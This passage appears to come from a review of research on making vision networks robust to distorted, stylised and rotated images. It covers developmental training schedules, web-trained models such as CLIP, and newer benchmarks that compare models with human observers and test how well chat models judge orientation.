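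On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fastest schedule, which spent the least time on infant vision, raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A slower one reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the slowest reached 0.90, which is within the human range.

Lu and colleagues tested the middle version on 16 distortions. When the distortions were strong, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on the group of distortions that includes pixelation and JPEG compression. Its accuracy against a standard adversarial attack rose from 11% to 39%.

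These results show that one training method can improve both shape bias and robustness, but not that shape bias causes robustness. The schedule is itself a handcrafted augmentation that overlaps with the tests. It includes blur, and deleting weak wave patterns resembles JPEG compression, which might explain some of the especially large gains in that group. When the researchers applied each of the three changes alone, limited contrast improved both outcomes the most. It raised shape bias to 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three changes together. Limited contrast could improve robustness by making the network use shape, or it could improve the two separately, as Mummadi and colleagues concluded about repainting.

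When Lu and colleagues presented the same range of blur, contrast and colour in random order, shape bias was clearly lower than with the schedule from infancy to adulthood, so variety alone cannot explain the schedule's benefit. Ordinary augmentation misses this benefit because it applies changes at random throughout training. The comparison concerns shape bias, though, and doesn't show how much the order matters for robustness.

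The evidence that the network learned to recognise shapes is also stronger for developmental schedules than for stylised training. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose parts are arranged to form a large abstract shape, much as a cluster of buildings might form the outline of an animal. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of the hidden shapes, and one trained on stylised images identified 14.3%, despite its high score on the cue-conflict test. The network trained on the slowest developmental schedule identified 36.2%. The one trained on the fastest schedule, which had kept its accuracy on ordinary photographs, identified only 16.4%, so most of the improvement required a schedule that favoured shape over ordinary accuracy.

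## What training on web-scale data changes

Most of the networks discussed so far trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs or on smaller collections. Developers now train vision models on hundreds of millions, sometimes billions, of pictures from the web. OpenAI, for example, trained CLIP to match 400 million pictures with their captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest. Researchers train open versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size.

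Models trained on web-scale data handle distorted pictures much better than networks trained on ImageNet. They may have learned to recognise objects despite changes that were absent from their training data, or the data may have included those changes, since the web is full of blurred, grainy and heavily compressed photographs. If the second explanation is right, web data acts like a very broad set of augmentations, and the models should still fail on changes that are rare online.

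### Catching up with people on distorted pictures

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 volunteers on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets came from the 2018 experiment and included uniform noise, low contrast, blur and rotation. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised photographs and cue-conflict images. Volunteers again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

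In 2018, people did better than networks on most distortions. In 2021, the best models were more accurate than human volunteers on 12 of 17 image sets, including uniform noise and rotation. People were still more accurate on blur, sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images.

The size of the training set had the largest effect. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures were more accurate than any such network trained on ImageNet alone, and they beat a vision transformer trained on about a million pictures. Design also mattered, since vision transformers did better than convolutional networks when both were trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures relabelled by CLIP was no more robust than usual, so better labels did not explain CLIP's success.

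Handcrafted augmentation still made a difference. Among eight networks that learned without labels, three versions of SimCLR did best on uniform noise, low contrast and pictures filtered to keep only fine detail. SimCLR's training altered pictures with crops, flips, colour distortion and blur. Networks trained on labelled pictures with the same augmentation behaved the same way, so the augmentation was responsible. None of these alterations adds noise, so the result on noise is another case of transfer to a distortion outside the training set.

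Several of the newer models also had a higher shape bias than ordinary convolutional networks, though none matched people. Stronger adversarial training gave networks a higher shape bias but made them worse at handling random distortions. Rotating the image by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%. Shape bias therefore predicted robustness no better here than in the experiments with edge maps.

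Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. If a person and a model are each right 95% of the time, chance alone makes them agree on 90.5% of pictures. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47.

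On the 12 test sets where models were more accurate than people, the more accurate models made errors that were no more human-like. On the other five, accuracy predicted error consistency with people almost perfectly, and models with large training sets, especially CLIP, came closest to people. Most models, whatever their design, failed on the same sketches.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from seeing similar images in training. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP was unlikely to have seen cue-conflict images during training, but likely to have seen many greyscale and low-contrast ones.

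### Distortions that are rare on the web

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report that they easily found pictures in LAION-400M with noise, blur, weather and digital effects similar to those in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle a new distortion. Mintun and colleagues had found the same problem with handcrafted augmentation.

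Li and colleagues made a new test from six distortions they judged too artificial to be common even online. One turns the picture into a mosaic of other photographs with matching colours, and another redraws it as short, bent vertical lines. A third imitates a digital glitch by sliding strips sideways and separating the colours. Two more cover the picture with geometric shapes or with "stickers", small patches cut from other photographs. The last brightens and darkens alternate squares of a checkerboard. Each distortion has five strengths, and the pictures belong to 16 broad classes.

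To check that the distortions were new, the researchers measured how far CLIP's features for each test were from its features for LAION. The distance was about 70 for the new test and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also performed worse on the new test. These results are consistent with the distortions being new but do not establish it, because a very strong distortion can produce distant features and poor performance even if the training set contains milder versions. At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers hid more than 90% of the object. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online, so it is safer to describe such distortions as rare in the training data than as absent from it.

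For comparison, 19 students viewed distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and then had two seconds to choose a class. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The "best person" and "best model" may differ from row to row. The last two columns show the accuracy of ViT-H, a large vision transformer first trained on about two billion LAION pictures, before and after it was fine-tuned on all six distortions.

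| Distortion | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitch | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The average student scored 47.0%, and taking the best student on each distortion gives an average of 55.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Web-scale models had thus become much better at handling distortions they had probably rarely or never seen.

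The models' lead over people came entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model were within five points of each other. Li and colleagues suspect that models identify some of the covered objects from the bits of background still visible. This method would produce right answers on this test but could fail if the object appeared in an unusual place. Error consistency between models and people never exceeded about 0.45, so the two groups still made quite different mistakes.

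Fine-tuning raised the web-trained ViT-H's average from 57% to 88% (last two columns), so most of the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them. Before fine-tuning, its average was a little over 60% of the way from chance to the fine-tuned score. The comparable figure for withheld noise in the 2018 experiment was about 10%. The two experiments used different distortions and strengths, so the figures are only a rough indication of progress.

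Pretraining on more images did not always improve the result. A medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, an extended ImageNet of about 14 million images, scored 47.1%. One pretrained on the larger LAION dataset scored 36.4%, but it also divided images into coarser patches, which may have lowered its score.

### Removing one style from the training data

A direct way to test whether a model can generalise to a kind of image, rather than relying on having seen it in training, is to remove those images from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers have done this with drawings and paintings, which are easier to filter out of a web collection than every photograph with some blur or noise. The main test is ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes.

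Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, showed that similarity to the training set matters. A CLIP model recognised 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. To remove LAION's advantage over ImageNet, they then found the picture in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test sketch and deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the sketch.

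Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 8.3 million close matches to the test sketches from about 200 million training pictures, then retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained on ImageNet alone would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers concluded that close matches explain little of CLIP's success and that it learned more general features because its training data was large and diverse.

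But the deletion had left most drawings in place. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the method removed very similar sketches of dogs but kept dogs drawn in other ways and sketches of cats. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained a classifier to tell photographs from drawings, paintings and similar images. Using the classifier, they found that a version of the 2023 training set pruned for six tests at once still contained around 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images.

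They used the classifier to collect 57 million photographs and trained CLIP on those alone. The table compares this model with two others trained on the same number of images. It gives accuracy in percent, averaged over several test sets from which the researchers removed pictures of the wrong kind.

| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
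| 44 million photographs, 13 million drawings and paintings | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without drawings and paintings lost more than half its accuracy on them and none on photographs. The loss was about the same with training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more photographs did not make up for the missing styles. The researchers tuned the classifier that filtered the training data so that about 98% of the pictures it accepted were photographs, which could leave up to a million others in the largest set. The result may therefore understate the effect of exposure to those styles.

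The model did learn something about drawings from photographs, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. A model that had trained on more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on them.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether training on several styles prepares a model for one it has not seen. They trained small CLIP models on photographs, then added clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles but held out sketches. In some versions, they added sketches of certain classes and tested the models on sketches of other classes. All the training sets were similar in size.

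| Training pictures | Accuracy on test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles | 30.1 |
| The same, with sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1 |
| The same, with sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9 |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on other styles provided about 43% of the improvement that training on sketches of the tested classes would have brought. But when the researchers held out quick doodles instead, the models failed on them even after training on all the other styles, apparently because doodles share too few features with other pictures.

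Adding sketches of some classes to the training data made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of the rest. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it was shown as sketches. When the added sketches were of classes that were not possible answers, this association could no longer cause errors, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Zaidi and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in networks whose training data included blurred pictures of only a few categories. A web collection with sketches of popular subjects could likewise make a model worse at recognising sketches of less popular ones.

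Much of the apparent generalisation to drawings therefore comes from having seen drawings in training, and part of the rest comes from the variety of the training images. None of these experiments removed blurred or noisy photographs from LAION, so the proportions may differ for distortions. The scores on the six artificial distortions suggest that generalisation contributes more there.

### Objects in unusual poses

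The web offers less help with rotation in depth. It has countless blurred photographs but few of a fire engine seen from below.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rendered 17 digital models of objects, such as a fire engine and a rocking chair, against photographs or a plain grey background. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright, then rotated each one about one axis at a time. Across 38 networks, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points when the objects were more than 10 degrees from upright. For most networks, rotations in depth were slightly harder than rotations within the picture plane.

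Networks with very large training sets generally lost the least accuracy. The largest version of Noisy Student, which had trained on 300 million pictures labelled by another network, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. But a smaller version trained in the same way did no better than many networks with far less data, so a network also has to be large enough to benefit.

The SWAG network was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, twelve times as many as Noisy Student, but did not outperform it. Abbas and Deny suggest augmentation as a likely reason, since Noisy Student's training included random rotations and shears, while SWAG's included only crops and flips. The two networks also differ in design and labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

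Noisy Student learned something fairly narrow from that augmentation. It was very robust when the whole image was rotated, as the augmentation had done. It made more errors when only the object was rotated against an upright background, and still more when the object was rotated in depth. Cooper and colleagues had found a similar limit in much smaller networks.

Combining changes lowered accuracy more than making them separately. When the researchers turned objects about all three axes and varied their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points, and even Noisy Student was right only 75% of the time. For most networks, accuracy on the combination was close to the product of the accuracies on the separate changes. For example, a network that is right 90% of the time when an object changes size and 80% when it turns would be right about 72% of the time when the object does both.

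The problem was smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny compared pictures that workers had taken while walking around everyday objects with ordinary photographs of the same classes. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on the workers' pictures on average, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. Someone walking around a park bench sees it from every side but seldom from below. Web-scale training may therefore be enough for common viewpoints but not for rare ones, as the exposure account predicts.

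### People given more time

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that people would avoid many of these errors. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 147 pictures of 51 objects, upright or rotated in depth, without backgrounds. People and models chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50%. Volunteers saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and later without a time limit. The table shows accuracy in percent for people, for networks that only classify pictures, and for models that also process text.

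| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Rotation did not affect people who could look at each picture for as long as they liked, and they took about two seconds on average. When they could look for only 40 milliseconds, people did about as well as SWAG. The researchers suggest that the extra time lets the brain gather more evidence or pass signals back and forth between visual areas, which the five vision networks cannot do because they process each picture in a single pass.

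Volunteers in the 2021 comparison saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and they might have regained some of their lead with longer viewing. A time limit is reasonable when comparing people with single-pass networks, but a test with that limit does not measure the best that human vision can do.

The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues used a network called Noisy Student to help select the poses. It failed on 45 of the 96 rotated pictures, and for those they used its wrong answer as the alternative name. They left Noisy Student out of the comparison, but similar networks tend to make similar mistakes. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the 51 rotated pictures that Noisy Student had recognised and 54.2% on those it had got wrong. People were almost always right on both sets. The selection therefore exaggerated the gap between people and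 networks, but there was still a gap on the pictures Noisy Student had recognised.

Gemini's score is hard to interpret. The digital objects were available online, so Gemini might have trained on pictures of them. It might also have trained on more rotated objects in general, or used the two names to reinterpret the image. Google has published too little about the training data to decide between these explanations. Claude, GPT-4o and SigLIP, a successor to CLIP that scored 84.0%, also had both names and did worse, so the names alone do not explain Gemini's score. The chat models in this test date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

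### Reporting how far a picture has turned

More recent tests of chat models mostly measure whether a model can identify orientation. A model can recognise a rotated object without identifying its angle, so a poor score on these tests does not show that the model fails to recognise what is in the picture.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs and asked whether each had been turned 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise. They left out pictures whose orientation was unclear, such as a tabletop seen from above. People tested on 50 pictures were right more than 97% of the time at every angle.

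Nearly all the models recognised upright pictures as upright, and many recognised upside-down ones. None reliably told 90 from 270 degrees, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the larger set of 300 pictures, GPT-4o identified the rotation correctly for 99% of pictures at 0 degrees, 93% at 180, 69% at 90 and 19% at 270. That pattern would arise if the model usually noticed that a picture was on its side but did not know which way, and guessed 90 degrees more often than 270. GPT-4o had also named 84.8% of the objects correctly in the test by Ollikka and colleagues, so a model can be good at naming objects and still be poor at telling which way a picture has been turned.

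Scene descriptions, depth maps and instructions to reason step by step did not consistently improve accuracy. Showing the picture with three more rotated copies helped the reasoning models somewhat, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees by 15 points. When Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on rotated pictures from another source, it became much better at 180 degrees, but whenever it improved at either 90 or 270 degrees, it got worse at the other.

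*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, March 2026) presents a broader test, with 33,656 multiple-choice questions about object orientation. Some ask for a category, such as whether a car faces the camera, and others for a measurement, such as the angle it has turned through. A box marks each object, so models don't have to find it.

The highest average among 24 models was 54.2% on questions about categories, where random guessing would give about 26%, and 45.0% on questions about measurements, where guessing would give about 17%. Models had the most trouble with rotations about several axes and with questions asked from another object's point of view. On a sample of 700 questions with three possible answers, experts reached up to 92%, and the best commercial model scored roughly 20 points lower. The models included GPT-5-mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Companies have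 since released stronger models, which were not tested.

Targeted training helped much more here than it had with sideways photographs. Tasnim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on about 27,000 of their questions and raised its accuracy on new ones by 37 to 43 points. The model also improved on three other tests of spatial reasoning, by up to 27 points on one set of questions. Much of its weakness therefore came from its original training data, even though that data included a very large number of pictures.
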